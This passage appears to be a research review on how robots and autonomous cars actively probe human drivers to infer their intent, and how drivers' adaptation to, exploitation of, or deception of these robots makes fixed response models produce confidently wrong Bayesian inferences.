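# Misleading intent inferences when people adapt to or exploit a robot's probing

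## How robots probe people to infer intent

An autonomous car that needs to change lanes can nudge toward the next lane and watch whether the driver there yields. If she brakes, she has seen the car and will probably let it in, but if she keeps her speed, she may well be looking at her phone, and the car should move back. Human drivers do this to one another too. Roboticists call it probing, or active information gathering, and for about ten years researchers have been building it into machines that have to work out what a nearby person is like or is trying to do. Most of the work concerns cars, though some concerns kitchens and games. A household robot that asks a question instead of acting is doing much the same thing.

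A *probe* is an action or question that the robot picks because the reaction should reveal the person's *type*, θ, which is a goal, preference, driving style or any other hidden trait stable enough to be worth finding out. The robot can't interpret a reaction without knowing how different types tend to react. Braking, for example, is evidence of attention only if attentive drivers brake more often than distracted ones. Someone has to give the robot this knowledge in advance as a *response model*, which assigns a probability to each reaction, given the situation, the robot's action and the person's type. The robot can then keep a *belief*, a probability distribution over types, and use the model to update it after every reaction.

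Everything the robot concludes about a person therefore depends on the response model. This does no harm as long as people react the way the model assumes, but they may react differently once they learn what the robot does next.

### Adaptation, exploitation and deception

Suppose the driver in the next lane does not brake. She may be distracted, but there are other possible explanations. She may have met this kind of car twenty times and learned that it always drifts back, so she no longer slows down. This is *adaptation*, a change in a person's reactions that comes from experience of the robot, with or without any wish to mislead it. She may instead be in a hurry, know that the car gives way to anyone who doesn't, and keep her speed up to get past the merge first. This is *exploitation*, the use of a known robot habit, such as yielding, to gain at the robot's expense. Or she may hold her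 speed so that the car will conclude she is distracted and keep clear of her for the next few miles. This is *deception*, choosing an action, or an answer, in order to change what the robot believes.

The car's sensors record a vehicle at constant speed in each case, but the drivers have different reasons, which call for different remedies. One way to tell exploitation from deception is to ask whether the driver would behave the same way toward a car that kept no belief about her. The driver in a hurry would, since a car that yields by a fixed rule is just as easy to push past, but the driver who pretends to be distracted would have no reason to pretend. Someone can also deceive the robot in order to exploit it. Deception doesn't require a hostile motive, since a nervous learner might exaggerate her hesitation so that other cars give her room.

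### The 2016 method, step by step

Most of this literature starts from *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016). Before it, robots mostly estimated people's internal state passively, by watching them, updating a guess and acting on it. In principle, a robot could calculate exactly how much a piece of information is worth by solving the whole problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden. But nobody could solve such problems fast enough for continuous driving, and the usual approximations left out the robot's ability to act in order to learn. Sadigh and colleagues kept that ability and approximated other parts of the problem.

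Their method begins with an ordinary Bayesian update. Write x for the physical state (positions, headings, speeds), a for the robot's action, h for the human's reaction and b for the belief. After each reaction the new belief b′ is

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(h | x, a, θ)

where ∝ means that the robot rescales the results so that they add up to one. Some invented numbers help. Say the car starts undecided, with probability 0.5 on "attentive" and 0.5 on "distracted", and say attentive drivers brake for a nudge with probability 0.9 and distracted ones with probability 0.2. If the driver brakes, the two products are 0.45 and 0.10, and the probability of "attentive" rises to about 0.82. If she does not brake, it falls to about 0.11.

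The 0.9 and the 0.2 have to come from somewhere, and this is the job of the response model. Sadigh and colleagues assume that each type of person has a reward function R, a score for how good an outcome is in that person's eyes, and that reactions with lower reward are exponentially less likely:

P(h | x, a, θ) ∝ exp(R(x, a, h; θ))

Roboticists often call this the Boltzmann model, or describe the person as "noisily" rational, meaning that she usually does what is best for her, makes small mistakes fairly often and makes large ones rarely. The probabilities depend only on differences in reward. If braking is worth 2.2 units more than holding speed to an attentive driver, she is e^2.2, or about nine, times as likely to brake as to hold speed, which gives the 0.9 probability of braking. If braking is worth 1.4 units less than holding speed to a distracted driver, who gives little weight to a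 collision she hasn't noticed coming, the same formula gives 0.2.

Next the robot has to choose its action. It scores a belief by its entropy,

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log b(θ)

which is highest when all types are equally probable and zero when the robot is certain. The information gain of an action is the drop in entropy that it brings about. For each candidate plan over a short horizon, the robot predicts what every type of person would do, works out the belief it would then hold, and averages the remaining entropy over types, weighted by its current belief. The best probe is the plan that leaves the least entropy on average. In the invented example the car starts with 1 bit of entropy. If the driver is attentive, the model predicts braking, which leaves 0.68 bits; if she is distracted, it predicts constant speed, which leaves 0.50. The nudge thus leaves 0.59 bits on average and gains about 0.4.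 Staying in lane gains nothing, because both types would simply drive on. Nobody scripts the nudge. It falls out of the optimisation, as Dragan, one of the method's inventors, explains in her overview *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), because attentive drivers brake for it and distracted ones continue.

When the robot interprets a person's reaction after the fact, it treats her as noisily rational. When it predicts her reaction during planning, it simplifies by assuming that she is perfectly rational, knows the robot's whole plan for the horizon in advance, and gives the best response to it. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg model*, in which a leader (here the robot) moves first and a follower (the person) responds. The idea comes from a companion paper by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on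 Human Actions*, where they argue that cars that only predict other drivers and stay out of their way are defensive and hard to read. In an example on the paper's poster, a planner that treats the other car as a moving obstacle merges behind it, while one that counts on the other driver to brake merges ahead.

Finally, a car that cared only about entropy would be a menace. Sadigh and colleagues therefore add the robot's ordinary task to the objective, so that at each step it maximises

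H(b) − H(b′) + λ · (task reward)

The weight λ sets how much the task counts relative to gathering information about the person. The researchers chose it by experiment and describe the task term as at least a safety measure, since the car should keep avoiding collisions while it tests someone's reactions. They claim that the result gives better estimates of the person, but not that it solves the original planning problem.

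### What the 2016 experiments found

The simulations covered three situations: the car nudges into a human driver's lane on a highway, brakes in front of a human driver who is following it, or inches into an intersection. Each simulation compared an active car, which maximised the combined objective, with a passive one, which only avoided collisions and updated its belief from whatever happened. The active car formed the more accurate belief in every situation. The passive one sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones, or the reverse.

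The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, to learn a general driver model from trajectories that people had produced in a driving simulator. They then adjusted the model's weight on collision avoidance to create an attentive and a distracted version. The "distracted" model was therefore an informed guess about distraction. Because the simulated drivers followed these models exactly, the method was almost certain to recognise them.

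In the user study, eight people aged 21 to 26, all with a licence and at least two years of driving experience, drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each met both the active and the passive car, once with instructions to watch the road and avoid collisions and once while playing a game on a mobile phone. The car assigned an average probability of 0.66 to "attentive" when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted (F = 3080.3). These averages pool the active and passive cars, so they don't measure the accuracy of probing. The evidence for probing is the interaction between car type and driver attention (F = 1444.8). The active car assigned a higher probability to "attentive" than the passive car did when drivers were attentive, and a lower one when they were distracted.

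This was a convincing proof of concept but a weak measurement. F values in the thousands from eight people presumably reflect the many time points within each drive, and they give little idea of how other drivers would react. The order of the conditions also varied between participants, which is good practice for comparing conditions but averages out whatever people learn from one drive to the next, the effect of interest here.

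In the recorded trajectories, the active car behaved differently toward the two groups after probing them. When drivers were distracted, it moved back into its own lane on the highway, braked less sharply in front of them, and at the intersection stopped and even reversed to make room. This is sensible safety behaviour, but a driver who works out that the car gives more room to people who seem not to have noticed it has a reason to seem distracted.

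The journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), reported that probing made the interaction more efficient and the estimate more accurate. Newer planners use the 2016 method as a baseline to beat, and its numerical results are now more dated than its assumptions.

### Two assumptions, and how one can fail without the other

The method assumes that the person's type stays constant during the interaction and that each type reacts by a known rule. These assumptions are distinct, though they are easy to confuse because both imply that people don't change.

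The first fails when θ changes. For example, the driver may put her phone down, or a defensive driver may lose patience with a car that keeps edging into her lane and become aggressive. Sadigh and colleagues mention the second possibility in their discussion of limits. They also concede that a reward function for each type may be hard to obtain and may be inaccurate.

The second assumption can fail even when θ does not change. For the attentive driver, braking beat holding speed by 2.2 units, but that margin depended on the car continuing to come across. After some weeks of commuting beside such cars, she knows that the car will retreat if she holds her speed. Holding speed is now safe as well as quick, so it becomes her best reaction. She is as attentive as before and dislikes collisions as much, but her expectation of the robot has changed, and the response model does not represent that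 expectation. The model still gives attentive drivers a 0.9 chance of braking, so when she holds her speed, the car infers that she is distracted.

The Stackelberg step adds to the difficulty because the modelled driver treats the robot's plan as fixed and fits her own driving around it. The real robot replans at every step and backs off when the human fails to react. A real driver can quickly learn that the robot will go away if she doesn't brake, but the modelled driver cannot represent this, because the model assumes that the robot's moves never depend on hers.

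The assumption that a person follows a fixed rule may be about right for a first encounter, because a merge lasts a few seconds and a stranger has had no chance to learn how the car behaves. The fixed rule is also a large part of what makes the predictions fast enough to compute while driving. The assumption becomes less reliable each time the same person meets the same kind of robot.

### The same assumption in later work

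Probing methods have improved a good deal since 2016, mostly in how they measure information and manage risk, but their model of how people respond has not changed.

In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) replaced the entropy objective with one that seeks the action likely to change the current belief most, but kept the exponential response model. Their main example shows why passive observation is not enough. A human driver follows an autonomous car at 20 m/s but would prefer to drive at 25 m/s. If the autonomous car doesn't probe, it never observes her going faster, and after 50 seconds it estimates her preferred speed at 19.86 m/s. The probing car estimates 23.56 m/s. However, the simulated follower is a standard car-following formula with fixed constants, because the paper explicitly assumes that people maintain their driving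 style. Wang and colleagues conclude that it could be worthwhile to relax this "static human model assumption" so that the robot could learn how the person adapts.

*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) gives the car a two-level belief about a human driver, covering both the driver's broad intent (aggressive, neutral or cooperative) and how the driver carries it out, such as by braking gently or suddenly. The car picks actions that should reduce the entropy of this belief while steering the driver toward cooperating. In the paper's worked example, the driver's apparent intent shifts from aggressive to cooperative during a single merge, partly under the car's influence, which somewhat relaxes the assumption that intent is fixed. The method still assumes that the link between intent and behaviour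 is fixed. The parameters for that link come from earlier data or expert judgement and "remain fixed during online inference", and the simulated drivers react "predictably" to the probes. Over 500 runs per scenario, the planner succeeded in 96% of lane merges and 94% of intersection crossings, compared with 82% and 78% for an earlier method from 2023.

These results are good, but the simulated drivers cannot remember previous runs, so the planner's success rate over 500 runs cannot reflect what a real commuter would learn from repeated encounters with it. The same limitation applies to the success rates of 94.6% and 93.2% that *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) reports for merges and intersections. The paper also proves that the loss from not knowing the driver's type stays within a limit that shrinks as the remaining uncertainty shrinks. The proof assumes that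 the type is constant and that the robot's stated uncertainty matches its real error. A driver who has learned the car's habits satisfies the first assumption but can violate the second. That matters more than usual for this controller, because it relaxes its safety margin as its uncertainty falls. The paper leaves behaviour that varies over time to future work.

Some authors explicitly rule out deception, even where the person might have a motive to mislead. In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a robot that moves through a crowd and provokes small reactions to estimate each person's personality. In simulation, this cut prediction error by 29.2% compared with passive observation. They treat personality as static and as the only hidden influence on behaviour. Citing the 2016 paper, they also assume that people will not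 act to influence the robot, on the grounds that people and robot have different goals. This reasoning is strange, because different goals would give people an interest in influencing the robot.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that steers people toward situations in which different goals would call for different next moves. In a simulated cooking task with recipes averaging 18.7 steps, the planner added 0.70 steps to the pair's work, compared with 7.02 for the team's adaptation of the 2016 method. The team then applied the same idea to hide-and-seek, a game in which the hider tries to conceal its intent. The robot seeker shows itself so that the hider flees toward a spot where its next move will reveal its goal, then slips out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. This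 works because the modelled hider responds to every sighting with the same evasive manoeuvre and then returns to its original route. Ghose and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a constant goal, a rational human who makes no mistakes, and a ready-made set of policies for each goal. In the trials with physical robots, one of the researchers steered the hider, following a policy from the set that the seeker already had.

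## What people learn from repeated encounters with a robot

In all these tests, every encounter is the simulated driver's first with the car. The obvious way to find out what real people do differently is to observe the same person with the same robot repeatedly, but few researchers have done this. Most of the evidence comes from single encounters with a machine that people have heard about or can recognise, and some comes from asking people what they would do. The results are mixed.

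### Thirty-six encounters with one car

In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), 55 people each shared a simulated road with an autonomous car 36 times, with 12 encounters each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car used the Stackelberg model from the 2016 method and treated each encounter as a new game. Its reward was the negative of the driver's speed, minus 10 for a collision, so it did best by getting in the driver's way to make her slow down or yield without hitting her. It was not designed to gather information. The model assumed that the driver wanted what her on-screen score rewarded, which was making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

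Forty-five participants took part online. They watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. The other ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured their lane progress, the distance a driver covered before the encounter ended. People get better at any simulator as they use it, so participants first practised on roads without the autonomous car until they consistently reached expert scores.

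Both groups gave way less by the end. Online participants passed the car more often in their last encounter than in their first (Z = −5.798, p < 0.001), and drivers in the simulator got further (t(29) = −5.952, p < 0.001). The simulator drivers' progress rose significantly on all three roads. Online, the change was significant on the highway (Z = −4.583) and at the intersection (Z = −3.838) but not at the roundabout (Z = −1.155, p = 0.248). Online participants had rarely yielded at the roundabout to begin with, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so they had little room to yield less. In the simulator, however, the roundabout showed the clearest change of the three (t(9) = −5.6, against −2.4 on the highway and −3.1 at the intersection). The different measures may explain this, since online participants chose between only two options, and that choice can't show whether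 a driver who always meant to go first has found a quicker way past the car.

One weakness of the study is that nobody met a harmless car 36 times for comparison, so some of the change could be practice at driving near another car, which the warm-up did not cover. Another is that the pooled simulator statistic counts each of the ten drivers three times, once per road. But the same shift appeared in two groups of people on two different measures, and practice can't easily explain the online result, because those participants had nothing to steer.

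Sagheb and colleagues measured how their car lost influence over drivers. The car did not estimate a driver's type, so it could make no errors of inference about it. Drivers slowed down less and less for a manoeuvre that had worked on them at first. This is indirectly but closely relevant to probing, because a probing car relies on that same reaction.

The change is adaptation by definition, but it is harder to tell whether it was also exploitation. A driver could have relied on the car's collision avoidance to get past, or could simply have learned where the car would go and steered around it, and the measures don't distinguish between the two. A driver could not have deceived the car to gain an advantage in a later encounter, because the car carried nothing over from one encounter to the next.

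A second experiment in the same paper used a robot whose behavior people could clearly exploit. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while a drone crossed their path. Under one of its two controllers, the drone always backed off when the person came within a fixed radius, and each person crossed paths with this version 25 times. The researchers noticed people insisting on going first more often as they got to know the drone, and it spent more time in reverse during the last eight crossings than during the first eight. The difference was not significant (t(10) = −1.45, p = 0.09, which must be one-sided, since the two-sided value would be about 0.18). With only eleven people, this result doesn't confirm the effect, but it is also weak evidence against it.

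Twenty more drivers then met each of three cars 60 times. In the example drives, the Stackelberg car slowed people down at first, but by the end they had found ways to avoid it. Adding random noise to the car's movements did not prevent this. A third car, which planned around the driver's adaptation, kept its influence, and drivers rated it harder to predict than the other two. The statistics compare the three cars over all encounters, not early encounters with late ones, so the experiment is weaker evidence of learning than its length suggests. Sagheb and colleagues also cite earlier work by Cooper and colleagues (2019), in which robots quickly lost their influence over people in a simple repeated driving scenario.

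### Exploitation at a first meeting

Even without practice, some people treat machines differently from humans. In 2021 Jurgis Karpus and his colleagues ran nine experiments with nearly 2,000 participants, each of whom was in the position of meeting an artificial agent for the first time. According to LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), people expected the machine to cooperate about as readily as a human would, but they were much less willing to cooperate in return and reported little guilt about it.

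The Trust game, one of the games in this research, illustrates exploitation. Players earn points worth money. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for herself with nothing for the first player. A second player who takes the 100 knows that her partner has already cooperated, so she isn't doing it to protect herself.

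None of this is adaptation, because nobody played long enough to learn. People's expectations of the machine weren't unusual, but they were prepared to act on them differently. A response model fitted to how people treat one another may therefore be wrong, from the first encounter, about how they treat a robot.

The effect is not universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and compared their choices with those of 604 people in the United States from the earlier research. The Americans cooperated less with machines than with humans, while the Japanese participants treated both alike. The Americans also felt bad about exploiting a human but not about exploiting a machine, whereas the Japanese participants felt no such difference. This contradicted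 the researchers' preregistered prediction that people in Japan would exploit machines too, possibly to a lesser degree. The games were very different from traffic, since each person played once, for a bonus of at most ¥200 or $2, and nobody could get hurt.

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, by Soni and colleagues, describes a Dutch field test with real cars. Eighteen people drove in a controlled environment, where they encountered an ordinary car and a "Wizard of Oz" car, which looked automated but was secretly driven by a person. The drivers' critical gap, the smallest gap they were willing to take, was significantly smaller in front of the supposedly automated car, and they left less room behind them after overtaking it. Positive information about how the car behaved led to closer interactions and more trust.

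That last result matters for probing because it suggests that a few words can change what people expect of a robot, and how they drive near it, before they have any experience with it. Soni and colleagues see potential exploitation in their findings, but drivers who trust a car more may simply think a smaller gap in front of it is safe. They would then be adapting to the car without wanting to take advantage of it.

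### Two studies that found little, and whether short exposure explains them

In a pilot study reported in *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), the British transport research company TRL looked for the same behaviour in a driving simulator and mostly did not find it. Sixty drivers read in an information sheet that automated cars avoid risk and obey traffic laws. They then made ten drives of a minute or two each. In four they had to cross a stream of traffic at a junction, and in six they had to overtake a slow car on a dual carriageway. TRL varied the share of automated cars in the junction traffic (20% or 80%) and how easy they were to recognise.

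At the junction, drivers accepted slightly smaller gaps when most of the traffic was automated, averaging 4.42 seconds against 4.62 (p = 0.04). This difference was in the expected direction, but the gaps drivers accepted in front of automated cars were not significantly smaller than those they accepted in front of human-driven cars. Making the automated cars easier to recognise did not change the gaps.

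On the dual carriageway, most people waited for both approaching cars to pass. Participants pulled in between the cars in 45 of 360 drives: 9 of 120 when the second car was human-driven, 15 of 120 when it was automated but hard to recognise, and 21 of 120 when it was clearly automated. TRL had predicted this order, but four people accounted for nearly half of these manoeuvres, and TRL rightly did not test the difference. One of the four said that automated cars were easier to pull out in front of because they "dropped back when you pull out", but TRL had programmed both kinds of car to do that.

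The other null result comes from American freeways. *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) is a report for the US road-safety agency that uses data from 2019. A research team disguised a Cadillac with "self-driving" lettering, a pod on the roof and an illuminated sign that could read "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". They drove it around a loop of Maryland highways, with and without the disguise, and recorded what other drivers did.

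Other drivers noticed the labels. About 30% of those who passed the labelled car looked at it for more than two seconds, compared with 3% for the same car without labels. But they did not take advantage of it significantly more often. Of the vehicles that moved into the lane ahead of the car, 13.5% cut in with a gap of less than 0.6 seconds when it had labels and 11.8% when it did not. The tailgating figures were 12.2% and 11.1%. These results rule out a dramatic effect, but not a rise of a few percentage points. Some of the statistically significant differences suggest caution. Passing drivers were more likely to move a lane further away from the labelled car, and drivers tailgated it less when the sign read "Automation ON" than when it read "Automation OFF".

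Short exposure is the natural explanation for both results, and both teams offer a version of it. TRL's participants knew about automated cars only from a sheet of paper, and Jenness and colleagues think the vast majority of drivers on their route had never encountered one. By labelling the vehicles, the teams could therefore test how people respond when they recognise an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, but not how they respond once they know how it behaves.

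Exposure can't be the whole explanation, however. The automated cars in TRL's simulator behaved exactly like the others, so more time with them would have taught people nothing useful, and an observant driver would eventually have concluded that the information sheet was wrong. In the economic games, people exploited machines with no prior exposure at all. Unlike the TRL pilot, the games rewarded exploitation. TRL paid its drivers £25 however they drove, and its sample leaned toward patient and careful people. A few of the drivers said afterwards that they would pull out in front of an automated car if they were in a hurry. An experiment by Trende and colleagues (2019) fits that remark. They told simulator drivers about the defensive style of automated cars and put them under time pressure, and the drivers merged into smaller gaps in front of those cars than in front of human-driven ones.

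People must also be able to tell that they are dealing with a robot. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which drivers responded differently to automated cars only when they could identify them by sight. The Maryland drivers could identify the automated cars but still did not cut in more, so recognition alone doesn't seem to be enough. No study here varied exposure while holding the reward for exploitation constant, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

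### What drivers say they would do

The weakest evidence is about people's stated intentions, but it raises the question of who takes advantage, which the behavioural studies mostly leave out. Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, used a questionnaire to sort 36 people into equal groups of aggressive, moderate and defensive drivers. Because of the pandemic, participants watched recorded simulator drives online instead of using the simulator as planned. They first watched six scenes from behind an automated car, which waited where a human driver would have gone, and six from behind a human-driven car. They then saw four more complex situations with each kind of car, such as a left turn across the path of an oncoming car, and chose an aggressive response, a defensive one or something of their own.

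Aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of the automated cars than of the human-driven ones. Defensive drivers showed no such difference. A strength of the design is that people saw how the cars behave before choosing, but they chose on a screen, where their choices had no real consequences. Opportunism may also not be the only motive, since aggressive and moderate drivers reported more anxiety and less comfort around the automated cars.

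If the pattern holds on real roads, it complicates probing for driving style. The aggressive and defensive drivers that the robot is meant to tell apart would differ both in how they react to an unfamiliar car and in how their reactions change once they know it. A response model fitted to first encounters captures only the first difference.

Surveys about imagined situations are weaker evidence still. Liu and colleagues (2020) asked about people's readiness to bully automated cars, and Ma and Zhang list that work among several studies which suggest that drivers may behave worse around such cars. TRL cites a 2016 study by Tennant and colleagues in which some members of the public already saw opportunities to "bully" automated vehicles, before most people had any experience of the technology. Answers like these show that people understand the incentive, but not how often they act on it.

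### Reactions depend on the robot's policy

A person who learns about a robot learns its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose its actions. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) varied the policy directly in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*. They had 50 New Yorkers drive through intersections in virtual reality, where each met an automated car twelve times. The car timed its approach so that both vehicles arrived together. It followed each of three policies in a third of the encounters: always yield, never yield, or respond to the driver using a neural network that the team had trained on encounters between human drivers.

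People found the responsive car the most relaxing and the least stressful, and the car that never yielded the most stressful. The car that always yielded made them the most hesitant. It crept toward the intersection at a slow, steady speed, and people could not tell its intent. One person called it "pushy aggressive", and another remembered sitting opposite a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco for up to 30 seconds while neither moved.

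These results describe how people felt. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed how the same 50 people drove, so the two papers amount to one experiment. Who crossed first clearly depended on the car's policy. Across all the intersections, the human driver went first in 10 of 195 encounters with the car that never yielded (5%), in 116 of 200 with the responsive car (58%), and in 151 of 199 with the car that always yielded (76%). Even the car that always yielded went first about a quarter of the time. People can benefit from a car's habit of yielding only if they recognise it, and these drivers had just four encounters with each policy, in random order, with cars that all looked the same.

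Broaddus and colleagues also estimated how drivers used their pedals from moment to moment. A *response map* gives the driver's input u, which runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration, as a function of where both cars have been:

u = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + c

Here x₁ and x₂ are the positions of the driver's car and the automated car over a three-second window that ends half a second before the input, to allow for reaction time. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant c come from regression. The researchers fitted 31 maps, one for each combination of intersection, policy and crossing order that had enough data.

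The maps differ between policies. At one intersection, when the automated car crossed first, drivers braked as the yielding or the responsive car came close. With the car that never yielded, they accelerated, apparently because they expected it to be out of the way soon. At another intersection, they accelerated earlier with the yielding car than with the other two. Unlike the crossing counts, the maps could differ partly because of how they were approximated. Each map is a straight-line approximation, and the three policies put the cars in different positions, so even a single curved rule would produce a different line for each policy.

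The response models in the previous section have no term for the robot's policy. In this experiment, a more detailed description of the situation might have made up for that, because drivers couldn't know the policy in advance and had to infer it from a few seconds of movement. More detail wouldn't work for a commuter who already knows the car, because the current scene may not reveal what she expects.

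### Robotaxis: counted events and anecdotes

Robotaxis now give many people the repeated exposure that the laboratory studies lack. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 short traffic recordings from Waymo's cars. They found 706 cases of a human driver changing lanes directly in front of the Waymo and 3,172 of one doing so in front of a nearby human-driven car. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the human-driven cars. But gaps under five metres were less common in front of the Waymo (9.1%) than in front of the other cars (14.4%).

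Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. Drivers may knowingly exploit a car that gives way, or they may have come to regard a small gap in front of a smoothly braking car as safe. In this report's terms, the second explanation is adaptation without exploitation.

A third possibility is that the smaller gaps have little to do with drivers' expectations. Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were usually faster than it was, by a median of 6.9 km/h, compared with 3.8 km/h for those who cut in front of human-driven cars. A driver who is pulling away needs less room, whatever car is behind, and this could explain the smaller gaps. Alhuraish and colleagues instead take the extra speed as a sign that drivers expect the Waymo to accommodate them. The gaps were still smaller when the researchers compared only cases in which the car behind was travelling at 40 to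 65 km/h, but that check doesn't control for how much faster the car in front was. The recordings are good evidence that people leave less room in front of Waymos. But they last nine seconds each and don't show whether a driver had met a Waymo before, so they provide no evidence that people learned to do this.

Crash counts are even weaker evidence of motive. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found that in 48 of the 78 serious crashes Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In half of those, the Waymo was stationary at a stop sign or traffic light. A driver who runs into the back of a stationary car has not exploited it. If her expectations played any part, she probably failed to predict that the car would stop or stay stopped.

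The evidence on motive is anecdotal, though some of it is very clear. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* quotes a driver who goes ahead of Waymos even when the Waymos have the right of way, because "I know that automatic car is gonna stop". She is plainly exploiting the cars. One driver's account can't show how common such behaviour is, and people who enjoy telling such stories are presumably not typical.

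What people have learned about a robot can also go out of date. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a Waymo product director explains that the company has been making its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive become disruptive. A pedestrian used to the older, stricter behaviour was surprised when a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front, and he correctly guessed that the company had changed the programming.

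## How a fixed response model produces wrong inferences

People who know a robot react to it differently, but none of these studies measured how this affects the robot's conclusions about them, so we have to calculate the size of the error. The rest of this section uses an example with invented numbers.

An autonomous car nudges toward the next lane to infer whether the driver there is defensive or assertive. It initially treats the two types as equally likely, and its response model predicts that defensive drivers yield to a nudge 90% of the time and assertive drivers 20%. Those rates are about right for drivers who have never encountered such a car. But drivers on this road have learned from many encounters that the car backs off when they hold their speed, so the defensive ones yield only 30% of the time and the assertive ones 10%.

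Suppose the driver refuses three nudges in a row. In the car's model, a defensive driver refuses with probability 0.1 and an assertive one with probability 0.8, so by Bayes' rule each refusal divides the odds on "defensive" by 8. Starting from even odds, the odds after three refusals are 1 to 512, which gives a probability of 0.002 that the driver is defensive. With the correct refusal rates of 0.7 and 0.9, each refusal multiplies the odds by only 7/9, and the probability after three refusals is 0.32.

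Even 0.32 may be too low. Both calculations treat the refusals as separate decisions, but a driver who has decided to hold her speed probably doesn't reconsider at every nudge. If the second and third refusals just repeat the first, the correct figure is 0.44.

### Why more data does not help

Here, more probing makes a hasty conclusion worse instead of correcting it. Suppose a defensive driver yields to three nudges out of ten, as often as her group does. The car multiplies its odds on "defensive" by 4.5 each time she yields and divides them by 8 each time she refuses, so after ten nudges it gives "defensive" a probability of 0.00004. With the correct rates, the same ten reactions give 0.82, which makes them fairly good evidence that she is defensive.

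The car's model is *misspecified*, which Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, define as being unable to match the true process at any setting of its parameters. The model has only two settings, a yield rate of 90% and one of 20%, and neither fits a driver who yields 30% of the time. Bayes' rule compares only these two settings, so in the long run it selects the less wrong one.

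The measure of "less wrong" is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p(h) is the true probability of reaction h and q(h) is the model's, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(h) log₂ (p(h) / q(h))

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how many bits worse a model predicts than the true probabilities would, averaged over observations. It is zero when the model matches the actual behavior and large when the model gives a low probability to something that happens often. A driver who yields 30% of the time is 1.49 bits from the car's model of a defensive driver and 0.04 bits from its model of an assertive one. Because of this 1.45-bit difference, each nudge wrongly multiplies the odds on "assertive" by about 2.7 on average. A better prior would only delay the error. A car that initially gave "defensive" a 99% probability would be back at even odds after about five nudges.

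The two settings fit equally well when the yield rate y satisfies

y · log₂(0.9/0.2) = (1 − y) · log₂(0.8/0.1)

which gives y = 0.58. Whenever a defensive driver yields less than 58% of the time, the car eventually becomes certain that she is assertive. It still gets the assertive drivers right, since a yield rate of 10% is closer to 20% than to 90%. The result is a car that calls every experienced driver assertive, is right about half of them, and is close to certain every time.

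Berk (1966) showed the general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, a Bayesian belief ends up inside a set that he called the asymptotic carrier. If the list of types is finite, this set contains the types with the smallest divergence from the truth, as Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) explain in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*. Berk also showed that the set can contain several points, in which case the belief may never settle. At a yield rate of exactly 58%, for example, the car's odds would wander up and down indefinitely. A longer list of types doesn't remove the problem unless one of them matches the driver. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that the belief also gathers around the closest candidates in models with infinitely many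 dimensions.

One natural response is to trust the evidence less, but Bervoets and colleagues show that the result depends on how the learner does this. Their example, which resembles the nudge, has two possible states. The true state produces a particular signal two-thirds of the time, but the learner thinks it does so one time in ten. A Bayesian learner becomes certain of the wrong state. A learner who moves only part of the way toward each Bayesian update, and a smaller part each time, settles at a probability of 7/24 for the true state. The same rule would leave the car with a probability of one in seven for a defensive driver, so the car would still be wrong but not certain.

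The more common way to discount evidence is to raise each likelihood to a power below one. With a power of one half, three refusals leave the car's estimate at 0.04 instead of 0.002, but Bervoets and colleagues prove that this method still ends in certainty about the same wrong conclusion. Their own cautious rule can also fall short. In a variant of the illustration where the Bayesian learner does find the true state, the cautious learner's belief in that state stops at 17/24.

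### Probes chosen for information they no longer carry

Even a robot that only watched people would make the error described so far. A probing robot also uses its response model to decide what to do, so a wrong model biases both the data it collects and the conclusions it draws from them. Tang and colleagues make this point about active learning in general.

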